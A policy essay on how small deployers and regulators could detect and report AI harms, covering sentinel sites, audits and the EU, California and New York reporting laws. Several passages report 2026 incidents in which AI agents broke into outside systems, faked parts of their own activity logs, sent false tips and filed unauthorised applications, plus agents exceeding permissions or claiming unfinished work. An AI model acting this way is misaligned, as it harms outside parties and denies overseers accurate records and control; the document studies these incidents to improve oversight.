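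MedSun cost the government about $3.5 million a year and employed the equivalent of 20 full-time staff. If the sites sent the expected 5,400 reports, that was about $650 per report. This figure isn't directly comparable with the €1.96 in Portugal, because MedSun's budget also paid for software, training and investigators.

Suppose an authority built a similar network for the hypothetical letter-drafting tool, which gives a harmful wrong dose in 1 of 2,000 letters. If 30 of the 1,000 clinics joined, their 9,000 letters a year would lead to an average of 4.5 such harms. If trained staff reported half of them, the authority would have a 39% chance of receiving at least three reports in a year. If all 1,000 clinics instead reported only 0.48% of harms, as in the five-stage example, the chance would be about 4%.

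Choosing representative sites is difficult. The FDA describes its sites as "loosely representative" of American hospitals, and it could choose from 6,000 hospitals, 17,000 nursing homes and about 20,000 other facilities. Drug Topics' *FDA strengthens medical device monitoring* reported that the network had recruited hospitals with at least 100 beds, which would leave out the smallest. MDDI (2005), a trade magazine, reported that the programme planned to replace hospitals that weren't reporting. A volunteer network for reporting AI harms would probably attract schools with a keen computing teacher, so it would also have to recruit some without one and pay for the staff time they lack.

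### Random audits and linked records

An auditor can compare a random sample of AI-written notes with their recordings to find errors that nobody noticed. Unlike a collection of reports, the sample also gives an error rate, because the auditor knows how many notes were checked.

If a tool leaves a false statement in 1 of 100 finished notes, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Auditing those notes at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. Twenty councils using the same tool could share the work by checking 15 notes each, which would take each council five hours. If the fault occurred in only 1 of 2,000 notes, they would need to check about 6,000 notes for the same chance, which would take 2,000 hours, so audits suit fairly common faults.

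Auditors can also find omissions, but to detect gender bias they would have to run matched pairs through the tool, as Rickman did. They would also need families' permission to keep recordings and would have to finish before the vendor deletes them.

Computers can search far more records than people can. The European Medicines Agency requires makers of seasonal flu vaccines to monitor the vaccines' safety closely and accepts mining electronic health records as one way to do it, according to *Enhanced Safety Surveillance of Influenza Vaccines in General Practice, Winter 2015-16* (de Lusignan, Correa and colleagues, 2019). *The effect of clinical pharmacists’ intervention in adverse drug reaction reporting* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese hospital where pharmacists screened doctors' orders for signs of drug reactions and sent in the reports themselves.

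A program could compare the dose in each letter from the drafting tool with the dose in the patient's prescription record. Across all 1,000 clinics, it could check 300,000 letters and find many of the 150 harmful errors without anyone having to suspect the tool. It would work only if the prescription was right and the letter was marked as AI-drafted. The mother's false sentence can't be checked this way, because there is no second record of what she was thinking.

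For a small deployer, the methods compare roughly as follows. The last two columns are judgments, since nobody has tested most of these methods on AI.

| Method | Main cost | Reach among small deployers | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training visits | A trainer's time, every year | Sites that someone visits | Harms that staff can't see |
| Report button in the tool | Software and sorting reports | Every customer of the vendor | Unapproved tools and subtle harms |
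| Protected reporting | An independent office | Anyone who has heard of it | Harms that nobody ties to the tool |
| Sentinel sites | Training and investigators | A few sites that stand in for others | Faults found mainly elsewhere |
| Random audits | Hours of checking | Sites that keep recordings | Rare faults |
| Linked records | Data access and software | Sites that share record systems | Harms that leave no second record |

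### What other industries suggest for AI

No single reporting channel would reach all the people who see AI errors. Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cyber security, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They looked at features including who reports to whom, whether the law requires it, who learns the reporter's name and what happens after a report. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond the kind of independent databases that AI researchers rely on.

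Several reporting channels can together capture most incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. AI reporting is unlikely to reach 91%, because a biased summary is far harder to recognise than a bird strike, but the FAA's figure shows that low reporting isn't inevitable.

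Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model for small deployers than aviation reporting. Pilots have a licence, training and one main regulator. The people harmed by a pesticide may be farm workers or shoppers, and the evidence is spread among doctors, poison centres, laboratories and several government agencies. Evidence of harm from a council's AI tool is similarly spread among the family, the social worker and the vendor.

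CSET proposes that the United States combine three channels for reporting AI incidents. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own accessible channel. A central framework would set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt, and an independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. Common requirements would help with a problem CSET found in health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare.

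Mandatory reporting would probably work better for vendors than for schools, because vendors have fewer forms to learn and more information to put in them. American hospitals under-reported device problems for years despite a legal duty to report them, and Paudyal and colleagues found that a change of reporting policy had only a minimal effect by itself. The voluntary channel suits a social worker who has caught an error, and the public channel suits a mother who has read her own file.

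### Reports from the people affected

Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which anyone affected by a particular AI system can report a bad experience. The organiser decides in advance what pattern of reports would make it act, then combines the reports over time. The organiser could be the company that runs the system, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a charity.

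In one hypothetical case, a non-profit collects complaints from people refused loans by a bank's algorithm, along with their demographic details. A single applicant can't tell whether a refusal was discriminatory, but with enough reports the non-profit might find that the algorithm more often rejects Black applicants in good financial health. Similarly, a hospital system that collects staff comments on its AI note-taking tool might learn that the tool tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. It could then warn its clinicians and the vendor.

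This could reveal some harms that look normal in each case, but only if people know that something happened to them. A loan applicant knows about the refusal, but an older woman whose summary left out her chest infection has probably never seen the summary. It may also be hard to persuade the public to report. Of the 28 studies that Paudyal and colleagues reviewed, only one tried to raise reporting by patients, and the increase after that Scottish campaign was not significant.

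Dai and colleagues have studied the note-taking case in a real hospital system, but in June 2026 they wrote that they knew of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI. Evidence that it would work at scale therefore comes from other fields, such as vaccine safety.

### Sharing the work between small deployers

A school trust, a health network or a council association could employ one person to handle AI problems for all its members, much as larger American hospital systems probably share the staff who test their AI. That person could keep a list of the tools each member uses, visit them to collect cases, and press the vendor for answers on behalf of 40 customers instead of one.

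Reporting problems need not take much time. If 40 schools each had two problems a year, and each took half an hour to write up and an hour to follow up, the total would be 120 hours, or about three working weeks. A single school would spend three hours a year, which might be too little practice to ever learn to do the job well.

Shared reporting has two weak points. A trust that chose a tool for all its schools may be reluctant to hear that it chose badly, so the person who receives reports should not be the one who bought the tool. Reports can also stop at the shared office, as 1,188 did at the municipal health office in Ho, so the office would need a standing arrangement to forward them to vendors and authorities. Independent clinics and small schools outside any network would still need another way to report.

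### Burden, poor reports and counting without learning

Small organisations can fairly object that they have no time for another form. Nine hours a year is manageable for a hospital with a risk manager, but in a doctor's surgery the work would fall on somebody who already answers the phones. Besides writing the report, someone has to work out whether the event counts and where to send it. Both American systems avoid some duplication by letting organisations send reports directly from their own internal systems. An AI scheme could do the same, and could let a small deployer send one report to one place and have the recipient forward it.

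Evidence from Normandy mostly eases the concern that easier reporting would give analysts too many poor reports. About a third of the family doctors' reports were well documented both before and after the short form was introduced. The share that concerned serious reactions fell from 41% to 22%, so analysts had more minor cases to read, but the number of serious cases rose from 82 to 160. For AI, a one-line report with the draft and version attached would often be more useful than a careful page without them.

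In 2016 the researcher Carl Macrae made a deeper criticism, that health care counts incidents without learning from them. The Welsh indicator is open to this criticism, since more reports can make a country look safer or more diligent even if nobody acts on them. Learning from reports takes more staff time than counting them. MedSun's 20 staff would have had about 270 reports each a year, or roughly one per working day, which left time to ring the hospital and ask what had happened. An AI authority without enough staff to do that for every report could count them all but investigate only a few, chosen because they are serious, new or easy to reproduce. It could then publish what the vendor changed, so that the next school to see the same error knows whether its version has the fix.

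## What this means for monitoring advanced models after release

Governments have begun to require the companies that train the most capable AI models to report serious incidents. The rules deal mainly with disasters and loss of control, and the time limit for reporting starts only when the developer learns of an incident. A developer that never hears about harm in a clinic has nothing to report, so both the developer and the government may conclude that the model is safe.

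### What the largest developers must report

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. These developers must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). "Serious incident" has the same definition here as it does for high-risk systems.

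The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets specific deadlines. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

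The Code also asks developers to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to tell vendors and users how to report incidents to the developer. If developers do this well, a council's vendor would at least know where to send a report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

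- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

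A risk is catastrophic only if the model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

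New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues note that its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* confirms that its computing and revenue thresholds also match California's. The main difference is the reporting deadline. According to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), developers have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

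| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Reportable event | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 72 hours from determining that it occurred |
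| Who receives the report | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | A new state office |

The EU, California and, from 2027, New York require AI incident reports, as Mengesha and colleagues noted in May 2026. Illinois has since joined them with a law that, according to Fischer and Presta, has the same 72-hour limit and essentially the same definition. Some papers published in 2026 state that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires these reports, but California's SB 53 does. Their claim is nearly true for schools and clinics, however, because the American laws cover almost nothing that is likely to happen there.

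### Why harm in a school or clinic rarely qualifies

The table applies the definitions to harms from the earlier examples, assuming the product runs on a model large enough for the rules to apply. The EU column is less certain because it is unsettled how far a fault in a vendor's product counts as an incident involving the underlying model.

| Harm | EU serious incident? | Critical safety incident in California or New York? |
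|---|---|---|
| A note-taking tool invents a sentence about suicidal thoughts | Doubtful | No |
| A wrong dose in a clinic's letter seriously injures one patient | Probably | No |
| The same fault harms 150 patients at different clinics | Probably, if any of them is seriously harmed | No |
| Marking software fails pupils of one ethnic group in dozens of schools | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental-rights law | No |
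| Summaries consistently understate women's needs | Possibly, but nobody would notice | No |

The 150 patients are well above California's figure of 50, but they were not harmed in a single incident. Even if they had been, drafting a letter with the wrong dose is not one of the three listed kinds of conduct. The law would not require these injuries to be reported, although it would require a report of an act of deception that hurt nobody if the act showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

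The EU's definition is much wider, and one badly injured patient may be enough, provided that news of the injury reaches the developer.

Members of the public can also report directly. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page, from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), links to a reporting portal for the public and developers. New York must set up a similar mechanism, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. But the form must include a question about why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a social worker reporting a false sentence in a file has no good answer to it. California's office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

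A school also cannot look up what others have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish anonymised, combined information from the reports once a year.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had entered or used outside systems without permission during tests. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks itself, for instance by browsing the web or running programs. In the best-known case, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

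These cases show who notices when an advanced model does something it shouldn't. In the table, the Hugging Face case comes from KQED, a Californian broadcaster, the next two from Fischer and Presta, and the last two from Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

| Organisation affected | How the incident came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | It detected and stopped the intrusion itself | OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test days later |
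| Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI told the government a month later, by email to a public inbox |
| Three companies, during an outside lab's test of Google's Gemini | A newspaper asked Google for comment | Google waited nearly two months to tell the public |
| US State Department, which received 20 incomplete visa applications | Anthropic reported it | The model filed them between May and August; Anthropic disclosed this in October |
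| Philadelphia police, who received a false tip | Anthropic detected it | The model sent the tip in July; Anthropic told the police in early October |

The organisation that clearly caught an agent without outside help was a technology company. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the public also learned of such incidents from independent researchers and government evaluators. Small deployers have none of these groups' expertise.

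The false tip is the most useful case for judging what a small organisation might notice. Police departments receive false tips from people all the time, so they may have had no reason to suspect that an AI model sent this one. If an agent sent a school a false report about a child's safety, the staff would probably look into the child's situation, find nothing and close the case. The agent's developer would find out only by checking its own records.

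These are only the incidents that somebody found, and developers have probably missed others. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, and that the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

### Whether anyone had to report them

A senior California emergency services official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for the state's reporting duty, Mission Local reports. Nobody had died or been injured, which rules out most of the grounds for reporting. The clause on deception is more debatable, because investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Officials evidently did not think this was enough, perhaps because the clause also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk.

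OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and that although the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, its view is not binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be.

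*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, and that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. On 6 December the EU was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

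If it takes months to decide whether a break-in by hundreds of AI agents was reportable, these laws are unlikely to lead anyone to report a wrong dose.

### Few complaints as evidence of safety

A developer could rely on a lack of complaints when deciding how to release or change a model. It might release a new version to everyone because few people objected when it was tried on a small share of users, offer a model to schools because businesses have used it without trouble, or remove a safeguard because nobody seems to have come to harm.

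If a trial produces no reports of harm, how strongly this suggests the model is safe depends on how many reports a faulty model would have produced. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an update has a fault that harms someone in 1 of 5,000 uses. It tests the update over 100,000 uses, in which the fault would cause about 20 harms. Assume that an update without the fault would produce no such reports.

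| Share of harms reported | Expected reports if faulty | Chance of no reports if faulty | Chance of a fault, after no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.48%, from the five-stage example | 0.1 | 91% | 48% |

The developer has good reason to go ahead in the first case but has learned almost nothing in the second, although its complaints inbox looks the same in both.

Wider access can make a model look safer. Suppose a model makes a harmful error in 1 of 1,000 uses. Its first customers are software companies, which use it a million times a month and report 10% of the 1,000 errors, or 100. The developer then opens it to clinics and schools, which add 5 million uses a month and report 0.5% of the 5,000 errors, or 25. Complaints per million uses fall from 100 to about 21, even though the model is no safer and harms six times as many people.

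Relying on complaints can bias decisions about safeguards. If a filter wrongly blocks a nurse's question about an overdose, she knows at once and may complain. But if the developer removes the filter and the model gives someone a dangerous answer, that person may never learn it was wrong. Most complaints will therefore tend to be about the filter blocking too much, even if it does more good than harm.

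Trends in complaints are more informative than absolute counts because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, they are less sensitive to stable reporting biases. If the same customers use a model as much as before and complaints double after an update, the developer should investigate, even if it doesn't know what share of errors people report. A flat trend is reassuring only about the kinds of faults people notice.

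Developers publish system cards and risk reports about their models' safety, but no recent one appears to explain how the developer weighed users' reports when deciding to release a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a way for people to contact them, and requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not require them to explain how users' reports affected a release decision, or to disclose how many complaints they received or what they did about them. It is therefore unclear how often developers treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

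OpenAI described a related mistake after it withdrew the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who tried it liked it. The update was too agreeable, a fault that people are more likely to enjoy than to report.

A developer could avoid much of this by stating before a trial how many reports it would expect if the model had a given fault. If the expected number is below about three, a trial with no reports is only weak evidence that the fault is absent, and the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on complaints, such as tests or an audit of a random sample.

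### When small organisations run agents

Agents are spreading beyond technology companies. Hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents were in circulation by early 2026, many of them for finance and business operations, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a post from the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University. Meta's agent system, Muse, reached over four million users within weeks of its release in September. No one appears to have counted the schools, clinics or councils that use agents.

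A note-taking tool produces text that somebody is supposed to read before it has any effect. An agent can send a letter, move an appointment or change a record on its own. Suppose a clinic's agent cancels appointments when patients don't answer a text message. The patients assume the receptionist cancelled, and the receptionist assumes the patients did, so neither has any reason to mention the agent.

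In some ways, an agent's errors should be easier to discover. Unlike a slightly milder summary, a cancelled appointment happens at a specific time and affects a specific patient, who may complain. The agent's log can also show exactly what it did. But the harm may fall on somebody outside the organisation, as it did in Philadelphia. A person who receives a strange email or a false booking often can't tell which agent was responsible, or whether it was an agent at all.

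US federal agencies call such failures "super intelligence control incidents". Hoefer describes voluntary guidance from October 2026 that defines the term as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

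The same could happen on a small scale in a clinic. Suppose an agent that is only allowed to manage appointments tries to open the payroll files, and a password stops it. That resembles a near miss, but the attempt might leave just one line in a log that nobody at the clinic reads. The clinic would have no particular reason to know about the federal guidance, because it covers the training and testing of advanced agents.

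### Models that no developer can observe

A developer can't monitor an open-weight model that a vendor or council runs on its own computers, so a lack of complaints about such a model is even weaker evidence that it is causing no harm.

The reporting laws do not solve this problem. SB 53 counts making a model available for others to modify as deploying it, so publishing the weights does not by itself exempt a developer from reporting. But the 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and it may never discover one. New York's governor acknowledged this difficulty when she signed the RAISE Act. According to Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), her memo said developers "may describe limitations on their knowledge" of incidents involving models that others have modified. That is fair to developers, who can't report incidents they don't know about, but nobody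 else has a duty to report them.

Small models can also cause serious harm. Matias and Zhang cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running on local computers could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. They argue that rules should depend on how much autonomy a system has, where people use it and what tools it can operate, not only on how much computing power was used to train it.

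Companies that host models for others to download or run could fill part of the gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that they publish regular figures on downloads, queries or users, which would show roughly how widely people use each model. But a download count would not show whether a clinic had used the model to draft letters or deleted it the same day.

### What three proposals would change

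GovAI would extend mandatory incident reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of the most serious cases, better ways to identify which agent took an action, and rules on what data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had carried out those plans. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.

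Hoefer explains why developers might want a safe harbour for incident reports. A candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, so it is as useful to a lawyer suing the company as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A small deployer has the same worry, but GovAI's brief covers only developers of advanced models. A safe harbour for them would not protect a nurse who had used an unapproved chatbot.

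In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or uses a model, because developers of open-weight models can't observe incidents themselves. They also call for common standards, controls on conflicts of interest, and infrastructure that makes reporting easier. This proposal fits small deployers best. But requiring every school to report would be a heavy burden without that infrastructure, and the paper does not show that the infrastructure would work.

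The 2025 California report proposes requiring developers by law to report certain events and letting users report voluntarily. Agencies that already regulate a field, such as medicine, would receive the reports relevant to them. The report recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it later, because broad criteria have sometimes buried important reports among trivial ones.

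That advice conflicts with one benefit the same report claims for such a system, which is finding harms that regulators had not thought to specify. A narrow list will exclude many of those harms. The conflict would matter less if the list applied only to mandatory reports and users could report anything, but someone would then have to read the users' reports.

| | GovAI | Matias and Zhang | California report |
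|---|---|---|---|
| Who would report | Developers | Companies and users across the supply chain | Developers by law, users voluntarily |
| What it adds | Near misses, investigations, safe harbours | Agents, open-weight models, common standards | Sharing with existing regulators |
| A council's invented sentence | Outside its scope | Could be covered | Could come in voluntarily, if the criteria allowed it |
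| Main weakness for small deployers | Designed for developers | Cost of reporting | Narrow criteria at first |

California is already reconsidering its AI rules, though none of the steps described here is aimed at small deployers. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the state's remaining tasks, which include making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

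### The case for putting severe risks first

Many people who work on advanced AI would say that incident reporting should focus on large-scale risks rather than on harms in places like schools and clinics. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, concentrates on such risks, including biological and cyber misuse and loss of control. An agreement among leading developers to share information is similarly limited to national security and public safety, according to Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

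There is a good argument for focusing monitoring on the developers of advanced models. An engineered disease could kill more people than all the wrong doses given in clinics, and only a few companies train the models that might help someone make one. A government office with a few dozen staff can get to know those companies well, but not 20,000 schools. Reviewing reports is also expensive. The California report cites an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost one US agency billions of dollars over ten years, though the benefits are expected to be larger. The known incidents of 2026 also support the argument, since they happened in developers' own tests or in tests that others ran on their models.

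The argument justifies having a specialist office handle severe risks and another body handle smaller harms, but not leaving the smaller harms unassigned. Medicine regulators, data protection authorities and school inspectors already exist, so a bioweapons specialist need not spend time on a wrong dose. The argument also gives no reason to treat the lack of reports that results when nobody is responsible for smaller harms as evidence that a model is safe.

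### Whether small deployers could give early warning

Wei and Heim write that one use of incident reports is to find new kinds of risk. Whether small deployers could help depends on the risk. A school will almost certainly never see a model help someone build a biological weapon. A council may suffer a cyberattack by AI agents. Its staff would see the attack but could not easily tell that AI agents had carried it out.

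Small deployers together are more likely than developers to encounter agents that exceed their permissions or claim to have done work they haven't done, because they use agents in many different settings. Suppose an agent oversteps its limits once in 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 20,000 tasks before release has an 18% chance of seeing this at least once. If small organisations then give the agent 10 million tasks a month, it will happen about 100 times a month.

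The staff would probably pass on little of this. If 0.48% of the cases reached the developer, as in the five-stage example, the developer would have a 38% chance of receiving at least one report in a month. That report might read "the assistant did something odd with the files", and a busy helpdesk could easily close it.

Software could do better by sending the vendor a record whenever a permission stops an agent. If this caught half of the cases, the vendor would receive about 50 a month. But permissions also stop agents for harmless reasons, such as an expired password. If that happened in 1 of 1,000 tasks, the 50 records would arrive with 10,000 others, and only about 1 in 200 would matter. The California report raises this concern about noise, which is serious for a government office.

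A vendor can sort the records better, because it knows what its agent was supposed to do and can automatically discard records of expired passwords. It could forward only the unexplained cases to the developer, with pupils' and patients' details removed. Trained staff at a few sentinel sites could check whether the vendor had discarded anything important. Developers have better access to their own tests and internal use, so they would probably still discover most dangerous behaviour first. Reports from small deployers would help mainly with behaviour that is too rare for those tests to catch, or that appears only when an agent has to use a clinic's old software and follow a receptionist's hurried instructions.
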